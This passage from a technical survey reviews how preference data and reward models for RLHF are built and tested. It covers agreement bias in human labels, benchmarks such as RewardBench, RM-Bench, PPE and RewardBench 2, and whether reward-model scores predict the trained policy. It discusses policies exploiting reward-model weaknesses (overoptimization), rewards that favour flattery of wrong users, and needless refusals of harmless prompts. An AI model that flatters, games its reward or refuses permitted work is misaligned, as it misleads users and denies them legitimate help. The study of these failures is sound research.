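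That left open how much of the preference for agreement was justified, since a good assistant agrees with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how far each reply agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time on a test set. The paper applied it to HH-RLHF and two datasets of overall preference. One consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies, and the other is Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

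Each figure in the first three rows below is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last row excludes ties and is calculated from the published shares.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
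| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Pairs won by the more agreeable reply, ties excluded | 59% | 59% | 52% |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is warranted. In Chatbot Arena, the preference is strongest where the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. Raters for Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that pushed back in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that whether human feedback teaches flattery depends on the raters and their task. A developer therefore needs to check each dataset to know how much of this bias its helpfulness labels contain.

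### Working back from the reward to the objectives

Such studies usually test for biases that researchers already suspect. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) is more open-ended and uses a program to compress a set of preferences into written principles. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) does something similar for the reward signal that a policy trains on. Its method, Obj-Disco, reverses linear scalarization. It starts from the total reward and estimates which objectives, with which weights, would add up to it.

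Obj-Disco needs copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. It repeats four steps until it has the number of objectives the user asked for:

1. It finds prompts on which the objectives found so far predict the reward badly.
2. A language model reads how the policy's responses to those prompts changed during training and proposes descriptions of the change, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
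3. Judge models score responses against each description, and the method selects the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. It keeps that objective only if several judge models score it consistently and the policy's score on it follows a smooth trend over training.

To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered objectives alone. When scored with the original reward, these policies earned more than 90% as much as policies trained on it directly. People who compared responses with one from the original policy picked the Obj-Disco policy's as the closest match 35.6% of the time, a modest lead over the 27.1% for the best of three alternatives.

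In a representative run on a small, publicly available reward model for helpfulness, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length and 0.08 to greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. In 20 of 34 runs, it found at least one objective that a judge model classified as misaligned. A version restricted to 15 objectives chosen in advance did so in 15 runs. A single run that finds no misaligned objective is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has none.

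Permissiveness isn't clearly a fault in a helpfulness objective, since the BeaverTails instructions called for it and a separate harmlessness reward is meant to counteract it. But a developer who doesn't know about it will misread the trade-off between the two objectives, because some of the conflict comes from how raters understood "helpful". The method also can't show whether an unwanted objective came from the labels or from how the reward model learned them.

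### Who the raters are, and what selection can fix

By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). HH-RLHF's labels came from a much smaller group of paid workers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences recorded in seven datasets, controlling for length. Refusing lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points in Arena, whereas in HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets therefore train on contradictory labels about refusals.

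Differences between datasets can come from the replies as well as the raters. PRISM, a dataset built to study how preferences vary between people, and Community Alignment both asked raters to start conversations about values. In PRISM, replies came from 21 different models and differed in style and in whether they answered at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four replies with instructions to express diverse values, so they differed in content. Raters can only express a preference about something that varies between the replies they see, so a broader group of raters won't reveal what people think about a quality that every reply shares.

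Many developers respond to these problems with clearer instructions and more careful selection of raters, and both raise agreement. In Ji and colleagues' BeaverTails project, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months. *DMoERM* (2024) found that raters agreed more often on overall preference if they first scored five separate aspects of the text. In *HelpSteer2*, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the team clarified its guidelines, and then to 0.79.

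Some of that rise comes from discarding disagreement. *HelpSteer2* collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most, and then removed about 10% of the samples because raters still differed too much. This kind of selection can create agreement even among random answers. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three always give the same answer, so keeping those three yields perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the five-point scale that *HelpSteer2* used, but it still raises agreement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI selected its labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This makes labels more consistent by bringing them closer to the researchers' views, which may differ from users' views.

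There is better evidence for correcting specific faults in the labels. When Movva and colleagues relabelled Arena comparisons in which voters had voted against refusals, they gained 37% on a safety test of reward models with no loss of overall performance. But they first had to decide that the voters were wrong. Researchers can check judgements of factual accuracy by looking things up, as Hosking and colleagues did, but they can check judgements of harmlessness or humour only against other people's judgements.

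## How reward models are tested

Developers train a policy on a reward model's scores, so good labels help only if the reward model has learned to reproduce them. Researchers check this with pairs of responses for which they already know the better one. A reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. For a test set *D* that pairs a better response *y*<sub>w</sub> with a worse response *y*<sub>l</sub> to each prompt *x*,

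$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\, r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) \,\big],$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Random guessing gives 50%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three replies about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The third repeats the error and adds a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored the replies 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. It ranked the correct reply above the short wrong one but below the long wrong one, so it got one pair out of two right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.01 means a chance of winning just over 50%, but pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap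 and counts the pair in full.

The score therefore depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. This reward model would have scored 100% if the test had included only the short wrong reply, and 0% if it had included only the long one. The score also depends on the prompts, because a model that judges conversation well may judge code badly.

### RewardBench and RM-Bench

The first widely used test was RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one better and one worse response. Many of the prompts came from existing evaluations of chat models.

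Reward models soon approached the maximum score on RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes results as close to saturation. Overlap between training data and the test may explain some of the high scores. The developers of Skywork, a leading series of reward models, dropped 4,957 pairs from a later release of their training data because those pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* also criticises the test's design for favouring reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. Researchers still report RewardBench scores, as in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

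Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench because test builders often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can pass by recognizing the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote most of both the better and the worse responses. For the chat prompts, the team got it to insert factual errors into good replies, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automated tests to find one right and one wrong. The safety prompts include 157 that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and for these the worse reply is a needless refusal.

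Each of the 1,327 prompts has a better reply and a worse reply, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every version of the better reply with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three, the better reply has the more elaborate style in three, and the worse reply has the more elaborate style in three. The table shows two Skywork models' accuracy, as given in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

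| Reward model | Better reply more elaborate | Same style | Worse reply more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The older model chose the wrong reply more than half the time when that reply looked more polished. The problem is almost gone in the newer, smaller model, at least for the kinds of polish that RM-Bench varies.

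### Human votes and checkable answers

Errors that a researcher plants may differ from those a language model makes on its own. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided planted errors in both halves of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

The first half consists of 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena, comparing replies from 20 models. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and just over half are in English. A reward model scores a point when it agrees with the voter, and ties don't count. Scores are low compared with the other tests. The best reward model in the original paper agreed with 66.6% of votes, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 70.6% for a newer Skywork model. The highest possible score is well below 100% because voters disagree with each other.

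The second half tests whether reward models can identify correct answers, rather than the ones people prefer. Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, where a program can check the answers. For each of 2,555 prompts, one of four language models wrote 32 answers. The team discarded prompts on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong, with some exceptions for small benchmarks. The reward model then has to distinguish right from wrong answers written by the same language model, much as it does during RLHF.

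With 32 answers per prompt, the team could also test how reward models perform when choosing among more than two answers. For every *K* from 1 to 32, they recorded how often the reward model's top-scoring answer out of *K* was correct. A larger *K* makes the set more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly. On the coding problems, many reward models showed this second effect, a small-scale form of overoptimization.

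### RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI replaced its original test with a harder one, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot. The team also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%.

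The last column gives the domain scores of the leading model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Wrong responses contain factual errors, often small ones | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | Only one response obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
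| Math | 183 | Only one response reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | One response declines a request that the others carry out | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally right | 81.2 |

To make the labels reliable, the builders kept a set of four Factuality responses only if GPT-4o and a Claude model agreed on which one was accurate, which removed about 30% of the sets. They also checked every Math item by hand. In the instruction-following domain, they took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model to avoid comparing a well-written response that breaks the prompt's rule with a poor one that obeys it.

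The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and many wrong ones. To do well, the model must score every right answer above every wrong one. The score gap between right and wrong answers must also be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

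Suppose one reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8, violet 2.6 and brown 1.0. It passes both parts of the test, since the right answers differ by at most 0.4 and brown scores 1.6 below the lowest of them. Another model gives red 5.0, green 3.0, violet 1.5 and brown 1.0. Both models have the same pairwise accuracy because they rank every right answer above brown. But the second separates red from violet by 3.5 and violet from brown by only 0.5. A policy trained on it would gain far more reward from switching violet to red than from switching brown to violet, and would probably learn to answer "red" every time.

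The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt affects it almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Random guessing also scores lower on the new test, but that explains only part of the drop. A 70-billion-parameter model that scored 95.0 on the old test scored 76.5 on the new one, which is roughly a fall from 90 to 69 on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 100. Malik and colleagues suggest that the drop may also reflect "metric capture", meaning that other developers had fitted their models to the older test. They base this on their finding that the two tests agreed more closely for reward models they trained themselves than for models from other developers.

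The test's builders also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Taking every response from one family of models would give that family's reward models an advantage, so the builders used responses from 20 different sources.

The highest overall score in their results is 84.1. The general-purpose language models they tested as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5, date from 2025. Later researchers don't always run the same test. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its method, so its averages aren't comparable with 84.1.

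### How far the tests agree

Wang and colleagues list results for many reward models on several benchmarks. The table shows four of the models, with all scores in percent.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 65.9 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
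| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 62.9 | 71.7 | 63.1 | 61.1 |
| *Guessing* | *25* | *50* | *50* | *50* |

The Skywork model leads on every test, but the ranking of the models below it varies by test. QRM beats ArmoRM by 10 points on RewardBench 2 but loses to it by 8 at predicting human votes on Arena, where QRM does little better than guessing. A developer choosing between them by RewardBench 2 alone would have picked the worse predictor of Arena votes.

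Malik and colleagues report much closer agreement. Across 17 reward models that they trained, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with scores on the other tests at 0.89 to 0.97. But three of the 17 were very weak models included as a control, and a few models that do badly on every test will raise any such correlation. The figures therefore don't show that the tests agree on which of two good models is better.

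### What an overall score can hide

Multi-objective training needs a reliable scorer for each objective, but a decent average score across many prompts can hide a failure on one objective. Wang and colleagues report that RMB, a 2024 benchmark with 49 everyday scenarios, tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In its harder format, the reward model must score the best response higher than several others.

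| Reward model or judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 63.1 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5 | 51.8 | 61.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 63.6 | 49.7 | 56.7 |

On RMB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Skywork model have almost the same average score, but Claude scores 7 points higher on helpfulness and 8 points lower on harmlessness. ArmoRM matches GPT-4o on helpfulness but scores more than 18 points lower on harmlessness. A language model chose the preferred responses in RMB, so these scores partly measure agreement with that model.

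ArmoRM is a multi-objective reward model that predicts separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. It averaged 90.8 on the first RewardBench, with 92.2 on safety, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). But it was weak on harmlessness in RMB when it had to pick the best of several responses instead of the better of two, which suggests that a good safety score on one test may not carry over to a test with a harder format and different prompts.

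Training data can also shift a reward model's strengths between domains with little effect on its average score. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two preference datasets, and it averaged 63.5 on RewardBench 2 with the first and 66.7 with the second. The second version scored 7 points higher on Safety but 11 points lower on Factuality, so the first is the better choice for scoring truthfulness, despite its lower average.

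### Testing a scorer for one objective

General benchmarks are a poor test of single-objective scorers because they count the better response overall as correct. A harmlessness scorer is not trained to prefer a correct sum to an incorrect one, so scoring 50% on maths pairs is not a fault. A helpfulness scorer trained on BeaverTails ratings should fail a safety test, because the raters were told to disregard safety. Developers can look only at the domain that matches their objective, but that domain may cover only part of the objective as they define it.

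In the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, the right response in every set of four is the one that declines, so a reward model that favored refusals would do very well even if it also favored them on harmless questions. Bai and colleagues blamed a similar gap in their data for over-cautious policies. RM-Bench covers the gap with 157 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Neither benchmark tests whether a reward model gives the worse of two unsafe replies a lower score, although a policy in training will often produce several unsafe replies to the same prompt.

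A reward model can also be tested on held-back labels for its objective. This checks whether it reproduces the labels, including any errors in them. But high accuracy doesn't prove that two reward models measure different things. Suppose that helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour the same response in 80% of pairs. A perfect helpfulness model, tested by mistake as a harmlessness model, would get those pairs right and the other 20% wrong. Accuracy on the pairs where the labels conflict is more informative for multi-objective training, because those are the pairs where the preference weights make a difference. Measuring it requires a dataset with both labels on the same responses, such as PKU-SafeRLHF.

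Wang and colleagues' reward model predicts 19 attributes and gives a spread of likely ratings for each instead of one number. They tested its helpfulness and correctness predictions separately, comparing the spreads with the ratings that several people had given the same responses on a scale from 0 to 4. The predicted helpfulness ratings would have to move by 0.80 points on average to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same spread for every response. For correctness the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures of the distance between predicted and human ratings. The evidence that the model can judge correctness separately is therefore weaker than the evidence for helpfulness.

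For the general benchmarks, the same team averaged all 19 attributes into a single score, so the results can't show whether each scorer measures the attribute it is named after. Humour is even harder to check because neither RM-Bench nor RewardBench 2 has a domain for it. A developer who trains a policy to be funny has to find or collect separate labels to test the scorer.

### One reward model for different wishes

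Multi-objective methods usually handle differences between users by weighting the reward models' scores differently. A developer could instead rely on one reward model to infer each user's preferences from the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models do this. In RMGAP the best response changes with the request, whereas earlier benchmarks treat one response as better for everyone.

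Each of the 1,097 test items starts from an ordinary prompt about chat, writing, reasoning or safety. Language models write four replies that differ clearly in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model is then given all four replies and writes a new prompt for each, designed so that only that reply fits. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal reply is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty reply with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so an item contains four replies and twelve prompts.

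Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on three measures. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model scores the fitting reply above one other reply. Best-of-4 accuracy is how often it scores the fitting reply above all three others. Consistency is how often it ranks the four replies in the same order for all three phrasings of a request. The last row below is a calculated baseline for a reward model that ignores the request and always ranks the replies in the same order.

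| Reward model | Pairwise | Best of 4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| *Same order every time* | *50%* | *25%* | *100%* |

These two models are the most accurate in the study, but both fail to pick the fitting reply about half the time. They beat the baseline by a wide margin, so they clearly take the user's request into account. But their rankings often change when the user rephrases that request, and the much larger Qwen model is far less stable than the Skywork model. The baseline also shows that consistency is not useful without accuracy.

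The results probably overstate the problem because the test counts only one reply per item as right, though several may be acceptable to a real user. They probably also understate it because the prompts are written to make the preference clear, while people often leave theirs unstated. Language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% by hand.

RMGAP is also limited to differences in style. For the Safety items, Zhou and Li looked for prompts that permit a safe answer and filtered out standard refusals. A reward model could therefore score well on the benchmark and still be unable to follow a user's preference for more or less caution.

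## Whether a reward model's test score predicts the model trained on it

A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that a higher score will lead to a better policy. Researchers can test this by training a separate policy on each of several reward models, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the policies. These experiments are small because each data point requires a full training run and an evaluation. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 did this or something close to it. All four used a single overall reward, so their findings apply to multi-objective training only by analogy.

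### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues, who built the PPE benchmark, had the public judge policies trained with nine different reward models. They chose general-purpose reward models that were popular, recent and high-scoring on RewardBench. Each policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics. The Llama model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model scored all 16. Each reward model's top-scoring response became the preferred response in a training pair, and the rejected response came from a random rank in that model's scoring. The random rank was the same for all nine reward models.

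The team then trained nine copies of the Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. The copies differed only in which responses their reward model had picked. For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared them with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, and saw the models' names only after voting. A Bradley–Terry fit converted the 12,190 votes into Arena scores, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

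| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Accuracy on PPE's correct answers | Arena score of the trained policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
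| *None (unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct)* | | | *1178 (1168–1187)* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The best policy leads the unmodified model by 38 points, which means it wins about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies, all trained with well-regarded reward models, scored slightly below the unmodified model. Their intervals overlap with its interval, so neither a gain nor a loss from training is detectable. A reward model's size was also a poor guide to how well the policy trained on it would score. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model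 scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version. The policy trained with the multi-objective ArmoRM scored 11 points above the unmodified model, again with overlapping intervals.

Voters may simply have liked longer or more heavily formatted replies, so Frick and colleagues recalculated the scores with a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The best policy's score fell to 1209 and the unmodified model's to 1177, and the same four policies still scored below the unmodified model.

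### How well the benchmarks predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between reward models' results on PPE and the Arena scores of the policies trained on them. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor. They also tested whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots in the same order as voters did, but this agreement had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. They suggest that ranking whole chatbots averages away the judgements on single pairs of responses, which training uses. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

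Nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, or from weak to nearly perfect. The study also calculated 74 correlations with the same nine outcomes, using five measures on each of five sets of checkable questions and seven measures on each of seven categories of votes. Even if none of the measures had predictive value, about two of the 74 correlations would be expected to exceed 0.67 by chance. But accuracy on votes is the obvious measure to try first, so luck is a less likely explanation for its correlation than it would be for that of an obscure measure.

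Across all nine reward models in the table, overall accuracy on votes correlates with the Arena score at 0.71, and accuracy on correct answers at 0.60. Without the two Athene models, the correlation for votes drops to 0.28. The votes test thus identified the two best reward models but was only a weak guide to the order of the other seven. (Frick and three co-authors also worked on Athene, though voters couldn't see which model they were judging.) A baseline that favours longer responses agrees with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieve. One of those three is OffsetBias, and the policy trained with it was the fourth best.

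PPE had an advantage over RewardBench in this comparison because the votes in the test, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Arena. The experiment therefore mainly shows how well Arena votes predict later Arena votes. The negative result for RewardBench is also limited, because Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Small differences among top scorers may reflect little more than noise or familiarity with the test. Both Skywork models, for example, were released before their developers removed training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench. RewardBench could still separate good reward models from poor ones over a wider range.

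For nearly every measure, a summary of a reward model's results across different kinds of prompt, such as coding, maths and easy questions, predicted the Arena scores better when it emphasized the weakest categories than when it emphasized the strongest. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. Frick and colleagues reason that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain. In their set-up, the response that the reward model scores highest out of 16 becomes an example for the policy to imitate, so any kind of response that the reward model overrates is likely to end up in the training data. But the rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

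### Picking an answer and training on the scores

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in two uses. In the first, the reward model picks from finished answers, without any training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven benchmarks of maths, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction-following and chat. For each of 113 reward models, the team kept the highest-scoring answer to every prompt and calculated the benchmark results from those answers. Across the reward models, the average benchmark result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

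Among the domains, Factuality predicted the average result best, and Math was an especially good predictor for mathematics and coding tasks. However, the team deliberately used a weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that it made little difference which one was chosen. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies when the answers contain plenty of mistakes for a good reward model to avoid.

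In the second experiment, the team used each of 17 reward models to train a separate copy of the same Tulu model with PPO. They measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately weak controls of the same origin | 3 | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
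| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same origin, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8, 67.1 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| *Policy before PPO* | | | *54.1* |

The nine reward models in the first row spanned almost 19 points on the benchmark, with no visible effect on the policies trained on them. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Very weak reward models did score low on the benchmark, and they trained poor policies. But the highest scorer of all 17, in the third row, left the policy at 54.5, barely above its starting point. That same reward model had been the best of the 17 at picking answers in the first experiment.

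Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and outcome is about 0.7, close to the figure Frick and colleagues report. Excluding the single worst control lowers it to about 0.2, so the 0.7 figure is little help to a developer choosing between several decent reward models.

The way the team reported results may explain part of the plateau. They took the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the scores leave out any later decline from overoptimization. There may also have been little room to improve, since a version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, about the same as the policies on the plateau.

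Malik and colleagues attribute the losses in the last two groups to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model share a base model, but different developers trained them further with different data. A smaller KL penalty didn't close the gap. The three Llama-based reward models also scored higher than the nine successful ones on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correct-answers half of PPE, so choosing by any of those benchmarks wouldn't have helped. The team advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

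Only five of the 17 runs involved a mismatch, and the earlier voting experiment shows that a mismatch isn't always harmful. InternLM2-7B has no connection to Llama, yet the policy trained with it was the third best in that experiment. The training method may explain the difference. When Frick and colleagues used DPO, the reward model ranked 16 fixed responses once, and the sizes of its scores had no effect. In PPO, the policy trains on the scores themselves, and the reward model has to score new text as the policy changes.

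### The same accuracy, different results

With real human preferences, it is hard to measure how much a faulty reward model harms the policy trained on it, because nobody has a perfect reward model to train a comparison policy on. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by using reward models in place of people. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as faulty versions of it, which gave 90 pairs.

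For each pair they measured the faulty copy's accuracy on RewardBench responses, with the true standard deciding which response was better. They also trained one policy on the copy and another on the true standard, and calculated

$$\text{share of the gain achieved} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where *J* is a policy's average reward under the true standard and π<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy. If training on the true standard raises that average from 1 to 3 and training on the copy raises it to 2, the copy achieves half the gain.

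Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several responses, and at 0.64 under PPO. The experiments with RewardBench 2 showed a larger drop in the same direction. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policy trained on the most accurate copy against its rivals, using an average that would be 1 if it always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. Under PPO, the average was 0.52.

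Using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation under PPO, from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most measures. For PPO, the most informative test pairs compared a very good response with a mediocre one, probably because a policy in training soon stops writing bad responses. Drawing the test responses from the policy's starting model gave no consistent benefit.

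Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should reveal in the simplest case, where the reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise. Suppose both are normally distributed, with variances σ<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup> for the true reward and σ<sup>2</sup> for the noise. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, *d* points of true reward:

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big),$$

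where *a* is the reward model's accuracy on random pairs. At an accuracy of two thirds, a quarter of any gain in score is real. At 75% half of it is real, and at 90% about nine tenths. If errors were always random noise, a developer could read the cost of a faulty reward model directly from its accuracy.

The results didn't always follow this curve. With one reward model as the true standard, picking from ever larger sets of responses hardly reduced the true reward. With another, the true reward eventually fell for nearly all the copies, even though some were about as accurate as copies of the first. A consistent tendency to overrate one kind of response can cause such a fall, which random noise alone cannot. The copies' errors in this study began as randomly reversed labels, whereas human labels contain consistent errors, such as trusting a confident tone. Accuracy may therefore be an even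 less reliable guide for reward models trained on human judgements.

### Why the size of the gaps matters

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why a reward model can rank responses perfectly and still train a policy badly. Take a policy that can write only two responses to a prompt, A and B, and ignore the KL penalty. The policy gives A the probability *p* and B the rest, and training adjusts a number (a logit) that makes A more or less likely. The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes on that number, is

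$$p(1-p)\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

Suppose response A is better than response B, and the policy initially gives each a 50% probability. One reward model scores A 0.01 points higher than B, and another scores it 1 point higher.

| Gap in score | Accuracy | Gradient | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two reward models have the same pairwise accuracy, but the first gives a training signal 100 times weaker. The last column shows reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across the responses the policy is likely to write. In this example it equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared gap.

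Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training for language models in general. The time needed to raise either the average true reward or the reward model's average score by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. The variance in the first row is 10,000 times smaller than in the second, so the minimum time is about 22 times longer, other things being equal. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one is fast if it scores one good response far above everything else.

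Many developers rescale rewards to a standard spread. This can widen the gap between scores, but it doesn't help when the large gaps are between the wrong pairs of answers. If a reward model scores a good answer 1.00, a mediocre answer 0.99 and gibberish −1.00, rescaling leaves the first two almost tied, so a policy that never writes gibberish gets almost no signal from the reward model.

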